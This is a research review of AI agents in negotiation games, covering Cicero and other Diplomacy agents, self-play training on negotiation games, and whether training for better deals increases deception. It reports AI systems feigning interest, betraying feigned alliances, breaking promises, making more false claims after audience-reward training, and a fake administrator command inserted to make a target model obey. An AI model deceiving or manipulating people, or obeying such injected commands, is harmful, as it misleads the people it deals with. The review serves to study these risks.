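| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient marked as a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |

On these figures, Cicero was about half as persuasive as a person and broke its word about half as often, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. Suspicion may explain part of the persuasion gap. Unlike the league's players, these players knew that some opponents were bots, and they got better at spotting the bots as a game went on. They also lied to Cicero more often, marking about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to one another. The 10.9% therefore reflects how people respond to a bot they can recognise as well as how well Cicero argues.

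The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. When experts checked about 4,800 messages, they agreed with only 20 of the 39 that the software had flagged, a precision of 0.51, and found 8 others that it had missed. If the software misreads people's messages more often than Cicero's, those errors account for some of the difference in the table. The software also checks only specific moves and looks only one message back, so it misses false offers of alliance, which make up much of what Park and colleagues describe. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Cicero could have kept its word on most individual moves and still deceived people about whose side it was on.

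The games were also short, with 14 movement turns and ten minutes of talk before each. Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per seat as people did, and Wongkamjan and colleagues suspect that inexperienced players couldn't keep up with the messages in the early turns. Longer rounds might help people, who rely more on building alliances.

### Planning compared with talk

The same researchers had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other to see what the messages contributed. In every game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three used ordinary language in a third of the games, could send only statements about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. The best condition, statements about moves, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

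The small effect of messages is informative, although copies of Cicero may respond to messages less than people do. The comparison with France is less informative, because a good starting position isn't evidence of planning skill. The better evidence that the planner matters is that Cicero beat more persuasive people and that related agents play very well without sending messages.

One such agent is Diplodocus, which Meta built for a version of the game without talk. Dharna and colleagues report Zijlstra's recollection of playing against it. In one game Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres, which is normally an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his. The support served no tactical purpose, and he read it as an offer to work together. He accepted and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling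 attack. He may have read too much into the moves, but if he was right, a planner can win someone's trust and exploit it without using words.

Cicero's advance was far more in planning than in conversation, particularly in planning around people, who cooperate only with partners whose behaviour makes sense to them. This kind of planning is a form of modelling other minds, and it is as useful for exploiting another player as for reaching an agreement with one.

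### Agreements and punishment in DeepMind's agents

Communication played a much larger role in a DeepMind experiment published the same year as Cicero. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, took agents that had learned to play without communicating and let some of them make binding agreements about the next turn. They did not change how these agents evaluated moves, so any improvement had to come from the agreements.

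In the simpler version, two agents could only agree not to attack each other for a turn. Agents with this option won up to 56% more often than those without it. In the other version, an agent could propose to each other player an exact set of moves for the two of them, and they had a deal if both then chose the same proposal. These negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. To find good proposals, they simulated how the next turn might go under many possible deals and looked for the one that fit Nash's bargaining solution.

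These results are compatible with the small effect of Cicero's messages. Cicero's promises weren't binding, whereas DeepMind's agents could rely on a deal and didn't have to persuade anyone in words. DeepMind's agents gained from that reliability and from working out which deals were worth making, which is again mostly planning.

Kramár and colleagues then made the agreements non-binding. Agents that broke their agreements when it suited them won almost three times as often as agents that always kept them. The researchers responded by making the honest agents retaliate against anyone who broke an agreement with them. Once most agents did this, simple cheaters won less often than agents that kept their word.

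A cheater that optimised against a population of retaliating agents learned to break agreements very rarely, but it still did slightly better than they did. Retaliating also hurt the agents that did it, so those that kept learning had some incentive to stop. The defence therefore works while enough agents keep retaliating, but the population is not completely stable.

This part of the work has a better claim to be safety research than Cicero. It examines when honest agents do well among dishonest ones, and the findings could be useful even to someone who doesn't want to build a stronger player. It required agents that were good at the game, but DeepMind already had those.

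### Language models without special training

Cicero needed a custom planner and a large archive of human games. Later agents based on language models, such as Richelieu, still needed some training for the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets any language model play the full game without such training. The software turns the board into text, lists the legal moves and passes messages between players. Even models with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, could finish games.

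In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, one of these small models. A model's score rose with the number of years it survived, the supply centres it held and how early it won. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 and Google's Gemma-3-12B last with 29.4. The scores correlated fairly well (0.65) with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a general ranking based on which answers people prefer. One exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which had the lowest rating of the twelve models but scored 38.1.

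Talk seems to have mattered less than strategy here too. Without negotiations, o3 beat the second-place model, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points. With negotiations, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers had suspected that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. The smaller lead fits this idea, but they did not test it directly.

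Changing the prompt also improved performance without any training. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the original instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions that pushed it to attack and said that holding still never wins. All of the improvement was in conquest.

For the persuasion experiments, the researchers set up a position in which every other country regarded one player as an enemy. That player had one round of talks to improve its standing, using a method the researchers had assigned. Mistral-Small, another small model, played all the targets.

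Lies changed a target's attitude 11% of the time. Sincere apologies were also fairly effective, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness achieved little. The most effective method, though not persuasion in the usual sense, was a fake administrator command that told the target to obey. The researchers let the player insert this command, and it worked 31% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success without the fake command.

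These numbers aren't comparable with Cicero's 10.9%, because a success here meant only that the target changed how it labelled the relationship, for instance from "enemy" to "unfriendly", even if its moves stayed the same. The only target was also one small model, so the results are better evidence of how easily Mistral-Small is persuaded than of persuasion in general.

Duffy and colleagues also counted broken promises, using GPT-4o to identify promises and judge whether the models had kept them. Over eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. Models mostly kept promises to stay neutral but broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another unit.

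The researchers call this betrayal, and suggest that models break the promises that would restrict them most. But the models may have been unable to do what they had promised. Staying neutral only requires leaving another player alone, but a support order has to name the right units and places, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The judge also counted failures to act as broken promises, so the figures mix dishonesty with incompetence, and more capable models might break fewer promises without being more honest.

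### Where the bargaining skill now comes from

The change from Cicero to this software suggests that general progress in AI now provides much of the skill that researchers once had to build specifically for Diplomacy. Developers did not design o3 or Kimi-K2 for the game, but both models can make alliances, plan attacks and negotiate in it. The correlation with general ratings also supports this, although it is weak evidence because it covers only twelve models.

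There isn't enough evidence to say that general models have caught up with Cicero. Duffy and colleagues ran no games against people or against Cicero, and beating six copies of a small model that often leaves its units in place is much easier than finishing in the top 10% of a human league, as Cicero did. But the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

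Researchers have also begun to study the conversations more closely. *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026) adds the accounts of play described above but no new measurements. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) criticises earlier work with language models for focusing on who wins, and adapts a classification of negotiation tactics to compare the models with people.

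Funding a project to train another strong Diplomacy player would now make less difference to AI systems' bargaining skill, leaving aside where Cicero's methods and authors went next. This weakens the worry that such a project would make AI systems much better at bargaining, and equally weakens the argument that someone has to fund it so that AI systems learn to cooperate. General progress gives less reason to expect that models will keep promises nobody enforces, and existing measurements of this are poor. A project that could tell a broken promise from a mistaken order would add something that training a stronger player would not.

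## Training on negotiation games and gains in general reasoning

General progress has made language models better at bargaining, but practice at bargaining could also make them better at other things, such as maths or science. The most direct way to test this is to train a model on negotiation games and then give it exams unrelated to negotiation.

In *SPIRAL*, a paper partly funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three games, one of them a simple negotiation. The models' scores on maths and science problems rose, even though the training included no such problems. Other researchers have since reused the games, providing some evidence on how much of the improvement comes from negotiation and whether ordinary training data would have done as well.

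### How the training works

The three games, Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation, are all short. In Kuhn Poker, each player gets one card from a three-card deck, and the players bet on who holds the higher card. In Simple Negotiation, two players propose swaps of wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. Each resource is worth a different amount to each player, and neither player sees the other's values. The player whose holdings gain more value by the end wins.

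The training repeats four steps:

1. The model plays a game against itself. On each turn the prompt tells it which player it is, and it writes out its reasoning and then a move.
2. When the game ends, the winner's result is 1 and the loser's is −1. A draw gives both players 0.
3. The training program updates a baseline, which is a running average of how well that role usually does in that game.
4. The program makes the model more likely to write what it wrote if the result beat the baseline, and less likely if the result fell short.

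For a game G and a role p (first or second player), the update is

b(G, p) ← α × b(G, p) + (1 − α) × R

A = R − b(G, p)

Here R is the player's result and α is 0.95. The advantage A measures how much better the player did than usual. The program then changes the model's parameters in proportion to A × ∇ log π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model gave to the text y it wrote on a turn, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction of change that makes this text more likely.

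The separate baselines matter because some roles are easier. Suppose the first player in Tic-Tac-Toe averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4. If the first player wins, its baseline moves to 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.43, and its advantage is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. If the second player wins, its baseline moves to −0.33 and its advantage is 1.33, more than twice as large. With a single shared baseline, the model would get too much credit for moves that won only because it went first. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

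In self-play, the opponent improves along with the model. Training a 4-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours on eight H100 chips, which is little compute by the standards of AI development.

### Gains on maths and science questions

Liu and colleagues averaged the models' scores on eight benchmarks: six sets of maths problems, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. They compared self-play with a simpler method, in which a model learns to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model won.

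| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base's gain is unlikely to be chance, since three runs with different random seeds averaged 44.5, give or take 0.5. But the three models that gained most are base models, which developers have not trained to follow instructions. Part of their gain may come from learning to work step by step and finish with a clear answer, which many other kinds of training could also teach. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had instruction training, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which already had extensive training in reasoning, gained only 1.4.

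However, practicing a game doesn't guarantee a gain. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker against a fixed opponent instead of itself, its average fell slightly, to 33.4 with one opponent and 29.6 with another. So better presentation habits probably don't fully explain the gains, unless those habits also depend on self-play.

Liu and colleagues think that the games teach ways of reasoning that also help in maths. They had GPT-4.1 label their model's reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, their model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, presumably because fewer maths problems call for it.

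Similar frequencies don't show that the habit came from the games, since a model could learn case analysis for maths and games at the same time. All 290 games were also Kuhn Poker, so this analysis can't show what the model learned from negotiating.

### Negotiation's share of the gain

Training on poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base's average to 43.4, and adding the other two games raised it by only 1.1 points. Gains from different games may overlap, so this small increase may understate what negotiation contributes by itself. A better test is to train a model on negotiation alone, and two groups have published such runs.

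One is in the appendix of *SPIRAL*. The other is by Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, who trained the same base model on the same three games but also rewarded the quality of its reasoning. GPT-4 scored each game for two things: φ, from 0 to 1, for how abstract the reasoning was, and ψ, from −1 to 1, for whether it deepened and adapted as the game went on. The new advantage is

A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

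In the Tic-Tac-Toe example, the first player's win has A = 0.57. If the reasoning is fully abstract and keeps improving, A′ is 0.57 + 0.2 = 0.77. If it relies on rules of thumb about the game (φ = 0.3) and gets somewhat worse (ψ = −0.5), A′ is 0.07. The method thus rewards a win more when the reasoning behind it might be useful in other tasks.

The table shows averages on the same eight benchmarks.

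| Games in training | Liu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Negotiation | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 41.3 | 40.7 |
| Kuhn Poker | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker | 41.3 | not tested |
| All three | 44.5 | 43.3 |

Negotiation came last among the single games both times, narrowly behind Tic-Tac-Toe. It still raised the first-column average by 6.0 points over the untrained model's 34.0. Practice at negotiation therefore seems to improve general reasoning in a small base model, but practice at Tic-Tac-Toe seems to do so too.

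Negotiation's share of the gain is hard to estimate more exactly, because Liu and colleagues report repeated runs only for the combination of all three games. Differences of two or three points between the other results could easily be noise. Adding negotiation to Tic-Tac-Toe and poker raised the average score by 3.2 points, much more than the comparison with poker suggests. But adding Tic-Tac-Toe to poker lowered the average by 2.1 points for no obvious reason, and nearly three quarters of that drop comes from two short maths exams, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

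The scores of Feng and colleagues are even coarser. One question on an AIME exam is worth 3.3 points, and their three-game model beat their poker model on AIME 2024 by two questions. They also reran SPIRAL with its published code and got 45% on the AMC 2023 maths exam, compared with 50% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same exam. The two groups seem to have scored the exam differently, and the five-point drop is only two questions out of forty, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on any single benchmark.

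### Winning at negotiation and deception

Bargaining practice might instead improve social skills that maths exams don't measure. Liu and colleagues tested this with games left out of training, including Truth and Deception. In this game, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to find out. The table gives win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A specialist is a model trained on only one game.

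| Model | Simple Negotiation | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe specialist | 30.5% | 79.9% |
| Kuhn Poker specialist | 28.7% | 81.6% |
| Negotiation specialist | 39.1% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three games | 33.2% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 46.2% | 75.5% |

The negotiation specialist improved by 33 points at Truth and Deception, and the Tic-Tac-Toe specialist improved by 30 points at the same game. Since Tic-Tac-Toe doesn't teach a model to lie, most of the negotiation specialist's improvement must come from something more basic, such as following the rules and keeping track of the conversation, rather than from learning to deceive.

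There may still be a small effect specific to negotiation. When the specialists played Truth and Deception against one another, the negotiation specialist won 55.8% of its games, while the other two won 48.7% and 45.4%. Winning depends on both deceiving and detecting deception, so these win rates don't show which skill improved. Feng and colleagues report that their model also won this game more often than SPIRAL's, 80% to 72%, but they played only ten matches per game.

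The results for Simple Negotiation show that general ability contributes a lot to bargaining. The Tic-Tac-Toe specialist was not trained on negotiation games, but it won twice as often as the base model. Liu and colleagues did not train the instruction-tuned model on any games, and it still won more often than the negotiation specialist.

### A negotiation that ignores the surplus

Swaps in Simple Negotiation can create a surplus, but the training reward depends only on which player gained more, not on the size of the surplus. This is an important difference from the bargaining that safety researchers hope to improve.

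Suppose the swaps in a game leave player A better off by 6 and player B by 4. A wins and gets the same reward as if the gains had been 2 and 1. If both gain 10, the game is a draw and each gets a reward of 0, as if they had never traded. If A is ahead and a last swap would leave A with a total gain of 12 and B with 15, A should refuse it, even if A's gain without it is much smaller.

The game is therefore zero-sum, even though the individual trades are not. Two players who understood this and knew each other's values would have little reason to trade, since any swap that helped one win would hurt the other's chances. Players trade mainly because they don't know each other's values, so each can believe it is getting the better deal.

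This game rewards a model for claiming value but not for creating it. Any gains in general reasoning from training on it may not predict the effects of a project that rewards agents for the total surplus or for avoiding breakdowns in negotiation.

The closest evidence on cooperative training comes from *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, which already reasons fairly well, on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi. None of these games involves negotiation, but in Hanabi the players work together and share one score.

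| Training | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7 |
| Hanabi only | 62.1 |
| Kuhn Poker only | 61.4 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe only | 63.5 |
| All three | 62.8 |
| SPIRAL, which includes negotiation | 63.8 |

The cooperative game raised general scores about as much as the competitive ones, so making training cooperative would not obviously prevent this spillover. SPIRAL did slightly better than the three games together, but a model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe came within 0.3 points of SPIRAL.

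All of these gains are small, and much of the improvement came from AQUA, a benchmark of maths word problems. The untrained model scored 40% on AQUA by itself but 81% when several copies of it debated the answer. It could evidently solve most of the problems already, so the gain may have more to do with how it presented its answers than with reasoning.

The training also improved results by up to 3.5 points on average when several copies of a model debated or divided up the work. Yuan and colleagues regard this as their main result. The models trained on competitive games did best in debates, while the model trained on Hanabi did best in the cooperative system. The type of game may therefore matter more for how models work together than for how well one model reasons alone.

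### Comparison with ordinary reasoning data

A developer who didn't train a model on games would probably train it on something else. To measure the counterfactual effect of the games, researchers therefore need a matched control, a model given the same amount of different training. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison, and the same method could be used to test grant proposals.

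Their main aim was to produce more games. They turned SPIRAL's three games into templates for placing pieces on a grid, betting on cards and trading resources. GPT-5 then wrote new rules within each template. A second language model used the written rules to program each game independently, and the researchers rejected games where the two programs gave different results. This gave them 26 new games, of which 13 use a grid, 9 are betting games and only 4 are negotiations. In one of the negotiation games, players earn a bonus for collecting complete sets of resources.

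The small models first learned to imitate the reasoning and moves of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as it played the games against itself. For the control, the same model solved ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and competition maths. The researchers kept only its correct solutions, removed problems that overlapped with the tests, and matched the total amount of text to the game data. The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks, which differ from SPIRAL's eight.

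| Model | Before training | Ordinary reasoning data | Three original games | Synthesised games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |

Training on the original games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 15.1 points, but training on ordinary data, the control, raised it by 15.3. Without that control, the games would seem to have a large effect. On the 8B Qwen model and GLM, the original games beat ordinary data by about one point. On Mistral-Nemo, they did 11 points worse than ordinary data and left the model slightly below where it started.

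The synthesised games did better, beating ordinary data by 1.7 to 3.3 points on three of the models, though they too fell behind on Mistral-Nemo, by 5.8 points. This is some evidence that training on a varied set of games improves small models more than training on ordinary reasoning problems, but the advantage is a fraction of the raw gain and doesn't hold for every model.

The two kinds of data are also imperfectly matched. By the reported counts, the same amount of text contained 8,208 game records but about 40,000 ordinary solutions, which were much shorter. Each model trained on about the same number of examples in total, so the model trained on games would have gone through its data eight times, and the model trained on ordinary solutions fewer than two times. The extra repetition may have favoured the games.

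Another comparison in the paper suggests that the game matters less than the reasoning about it. When the researchers deleted the teacher's reasoning and kept only its moves, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base fell to 28.8, far below that of the untrained model. The small models apparently benefited from training on a stronger model's reasoning about many decisions, and games are one convenient source of decisions.

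Li and colleagues didn't train a model on the negotiation games alone, so their results can't show what those games contribute. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the advantage of the synthesised games over the original three was concentrated in maths. The researchers attribute this partly to the betting and negotiation games, whose scoring involves a lot of arithmetic. If they are right, negotiation helped because the players had to add up what their goods were worth, and a task with the same sums and no opponent might have helped as much.

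The variety of games also seems to matter more than the amount of training data. With the amount of data held fixed, increasing the number of different games from 4 to 23 raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 59.1 to 63.5. With all 29 games, results stopped improving after about 1,000 examples. If so, a new negotiation game would be useful mainly because it differs from the games already in the set.

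### Gains on top of ordinary training

Games could still be valuable to developers if they add something that other training leaves out. Liu and colleagues tested this by combining games with reinforcement learning on 12,000 maths problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the averages on their eight benchmarks were:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Games only | 44.5 |
| Maths only | 46.0 |
| Games, then maths | 46.5 |
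| Maths, then games | 48.1 |

Playing games after maths training added 2.1 points. However, the combined runs included more training in total, and no run gave the model more maths training instead. Some of the gain may come from more training of any kind.

Li and colleagues also had their small models play against themselves after the imitation stage. Self-play on the three original games raised the 13-benchmark average by only 0.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the model. It improved bargaining much more, raising the share of match series won against an instruction-tuned Qwen model from 32.7% to 51.0% on new versions of the negotiation games. Self-play evidently still makes a model much better at the games it practises, even when it adds little more to general reasoning.

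With the synthesised games, SPIRAL's way of calculating baselines became a problem. There were hundreds of variants, and the model met each one too rarely for a running average to be reliable. Li and colleagues replaced it with

b = (K × y + κ × m) / (K + κ)

where y is the average result of K other plays of the same game in the current batch, m is a prediction from the game's rules and size, and κ sets the weight of the prediction. In the main runs K was usually 4 and κ was 4, so the two counted equally. If the other plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3.

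With this method, self-play on the synthesised games added 0.3 to 2.8 points. Li and colleagues seem to have reported the best checkpoint of each run, which would make these small gains look somewhat larger than they are. They also had no control for this stage, so we don't know whether reinforcement learning on ordinary problems would have added as much.

Companies building leading models already train them heavily on maths, code and other tasks with checkable answers. Those models are therefore more like the DeepSeek model, which gained 1.4 points from SPIRAL's games, than like a base model that gained 10. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one of Alibaba's newer instruction-tuned models, also gained only about one point, judging by its scores on the individual benchmarks. These gains come from all three games, so negotiation's share is probably smaller.

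None of the four groups trained a model with more than about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have. The smaller gains in better-trained models suggest that leading models would gain little, but the games were very simple. Liu and colleagues say that how well their approach would work in more complex environments is an open question. Negotiations with long conversations, several parties and real surplus to create might teach a strong model things it couldn't learn from trading wheat for wood.

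## Training agents to win negotiations and its effect on deception and persuasion

Most negotiation training rewards an agent for the deal it gets, and lying can get a better deal. This raises three concerns. The agent may deceive more in the game it practises. It may also get better at deceiving or persuading in other tasks (transfer). And it may become more inclined to deceive in general, even when winning brings no reward (a lasting change of propensity). Each concern needs its own evidence, because an agent could learn to bluff about prices without behaving differently elsewhere.

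### Feigned interest in 2017

The best-known early example is *Deal or No Deal?*, a 2017 paper by Lewis and colleagues. Two agents negotiated in writing over how to divide a few items. Each valued the items differently and couldn't see the other's valuations. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators and then practised to score more points. Some learned to feign interest in items they didn't value so that they could concede them later.

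The reward favoured this kind of bluff because it gives an agent something to concede. Suppose an agent wants only the hat, while the other player wants both the hat and the ball. If the agent asks only for the hat, it has nothing to offer in return. If it asks for both and then gives up the ball, it appears to have compromised. The reward counts only the points at the end, so a bluff that works earns as much as an honest trade.

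Deception within a game can therefore arise from the reward alone, without anyone designing it. But a few striking dialogues aren't enough to estimate how often it happens.

General-purpose models now produce deceptive bargaining tactics before anyone trains them to negotiate. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) quotes Gemini 1.5 Pro planning to "feign disinterest" in a product when it had only been prompted to reason before acting. A study that attributes deception to negotiation training therefore has to show that a model deceives more after the training than before.

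### Rewarding a better price

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes an attempt to turn two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, into better hagglers. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, with the reward

R = 0.5 × P + 0.5 × E + 0.5 × C + S

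P and E measure whether the model's commands are well formed and run without errors. C falls if the model is inconsistent, for instance if it accepts an offer worse than one it already rejected. S is the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal.

The table shows some of the results. The first figure in each cell is against GPT-4.1 and the second against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training.

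| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model's share of the surplus as buyer | 22.4% / 11.2% | 40.8% / 36.1% | 20.4% / 11.6% |
| 14B model's deal rate as seller | 97.3% / 94.5% | 49.3% / 41.0% | 99.0% / 95.5% |
| 8B model's rate of selling at a loss when no good deal existed | 4.0% / 4.0% | 0.5% / 0.25% | 4.0% / 6.5% |

The models learned to hold out for good terms through imitation, but reinforcement learning taught them to close deals again because they could only gain reward by agreeing. A failed negotiation always earned S = 0, even when walking away was the right decision, and so did a sale at a loss. After both stages, most results were within about two points of where they started.

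None of this measures honesty. The models could send any message alongside their formal offers, and the reward did not depend on whether the messages were true. The prompt also recommended pressure tactics. In one example transcript, a seller whose lowest acceptable price is $900 answers an offer of $950 with "I can't go that low", and later sells for $1,050. The researchers know every agent's true limit, so they could count such false statements before and after each stage to test directly whether training for a better price increases lying.

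The experiments provide some indirect evidence on whether the trained models misled or pressured their opponents into bad decisions. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini almost never accepted a losing deal from them, before or after training. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model that the researchers only prompted, pushed opponents into losing deals much more often. When o3 was the buyer and no profitable deal existed, sellers sold at a loss 5% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 did so 11.5% of the time. These figures would not capture lies that worsened a deal without making it a loss.

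### Learning from negotiations that people preferred

Oh and colleagues trained a model on a broader idea of a good deal. Their score for a buyer, MERIT, is

MERIT = 1.01 × (share of surplus) + 0.88 × (price reduction) + 1.10 × (match with the desired product)

Suppose a product costs the seller $400, the seller opens at $550, and the buyer would pay up to $500. At a final price of $450, the buyer gets half of the surplus and wins $100 of the $150 that the seller could have conceded, a fraction of 0.67. If the product is exactly the one the buyer wanted, the score is about 2.2. The score's weights come from a survey in which 180 people compared pairs of negotiations. The score predicted their choices better than profit alone, but it does not include honesty.

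The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on negotiations that people had preferred. These negotiations took place in simulated markets where either side could misrepresent the facts. With several products on offer, the model's average score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65% to 93%. With a single product, the average score stayed at about 1.33. Using the score in the prompt, without training, raised the average to 1.41 in both kinds of market, so with several products, prompting alone achieved most of the gain in score.

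The model may have learned to deceive, given where its examples came from, but Oh and colleagues did not compare its honesty before and after training. Their evidence that deception helps buyers in these markets is also weak. They report that buyers scored about 0.10 higher in markets that allow deception than in the plain market, and that their deal rate was over 10 percentage points higher. However, the plain market had only one product, and the comparison seems to include deceptive markets with several, where agreement is easier because a buyer can switch to another item. In single-product markets alone, the average score over the five models they tested rises from 1.20 to 1.27 when deception is allowed, and the deal rate stays at about 78%. GPT-4o's score falls slightly. Sellers could deceive too, so even a clear gain for buyers would not have shown that their own lies caused it.

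### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, counted false statements before and after training. Their models didn't negotiate, since the audience could only choose between two messages. But as in many negotiation games, the reward depended on someone else's choice. A message was rewarded only if the audience chose it.

They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks: writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. In the other method, it also learned to predict the comments, by minimising

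loss = −log π(m) − Σ log π(tᵢ)

where π is the probability that the model gives to a text, m is the winning message and tᵢ is the comment from audience member i. The idea was that comments tell the model which parts of a message worked.

The table shows results for the second method on new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims, and human raters confirmed that its checks were accurate.

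| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. People also seem to have liked the trained model's pitches, as Llama's trained version won 56.2% of 925 comparisons by human participants.

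The increases look larger as relative changes. The paper's headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. That is still worrying, but the check detected no false claim in more than 95% of the posts.

Most of the models' improvement must have come from changes in the writing other than added false claims, unless the check missed many of those claims. Llama's sales pitches did 5.9 points better than an even split, while the share with a false claim rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, this would explain only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points. For Qwen's social media posts, false claims could explain at most about 3 of the 7.5 points.

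Two other results suggest the same thing. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading (0.9% to 1.4%) with almost no improvement in sales. On social media, Llama won more often while making fewer false claims. Some of the increase may therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning a small model on its own output, which could make it less accurate whatever the reward. The main comparison, with the untrained model, can't rule this out. A matched control trained on randomly picked messages would help, because any increase in false claims beyond the control's would come from selecting winning messages.

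Whether to call this deception also depends on whether the false claims were careless. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. This is false, but it may have been a mistake. But if training for an audience makes false claims more common, the audience is worse off whether or not the claims are deliberate.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that training can lead models to make more false statements within the trained task, at least for small models competing for an audience. The evidence for bargaining itself is older and more limited, because the recent studies measured prices and deals but not lies.

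### Transfer to other tasks and lasting change

All three projects tested their models beyond the exact training examples. The bilateral-trade models faced a new opponent, Oh and colleagues' model faced a new seller and other kinds of market, and El and Zou used new items. But the main tests still used the kind of task each model had practised. They show that a model can learn a general way of haggling or advertising, not that a model trained to haggle became better at deceiving anyone about something else.

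SPIRAL's game of deception is the closest test of whether negotiation training transfers to deception, but little of the gain there seemed specific to negotiation. Win rates in the game also depend on skill at both deceiving and detecting deception.

An agent that gets better at detecting lies is harder to cheat, but one that gets better at telling them is a danger to others. Social deduction games such as Werewolf are well suited to measuring these skills separately, because a few players with a secret role try to mislead the rest, who try to identify them. Researchers could measure a model's win rate in each role against fixed opponents before and after training it on negotiation.

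There is some reason to think that this training could make models more deceptive in other settings too. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on narrow, unsafe datasets and found that the models then behaved harmfully or deceptively outside that domain. But a dataset chosen for its unsafe content is very different from a set of winning sales pitches, nearly all of which are accurate. Researchers would have to test whether a small proportion of lies among the rewarded examples has a similar effect.

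To establish a lasting change of this kind, researchers would need to test the trained model where lying brings no advantage and nobody has told it to win. They would also need to repeat the test after the kind of further training that developers do before releasing a model, since this might remove the change. The studies of negotiation training above neither establish such a change nor rule it out.

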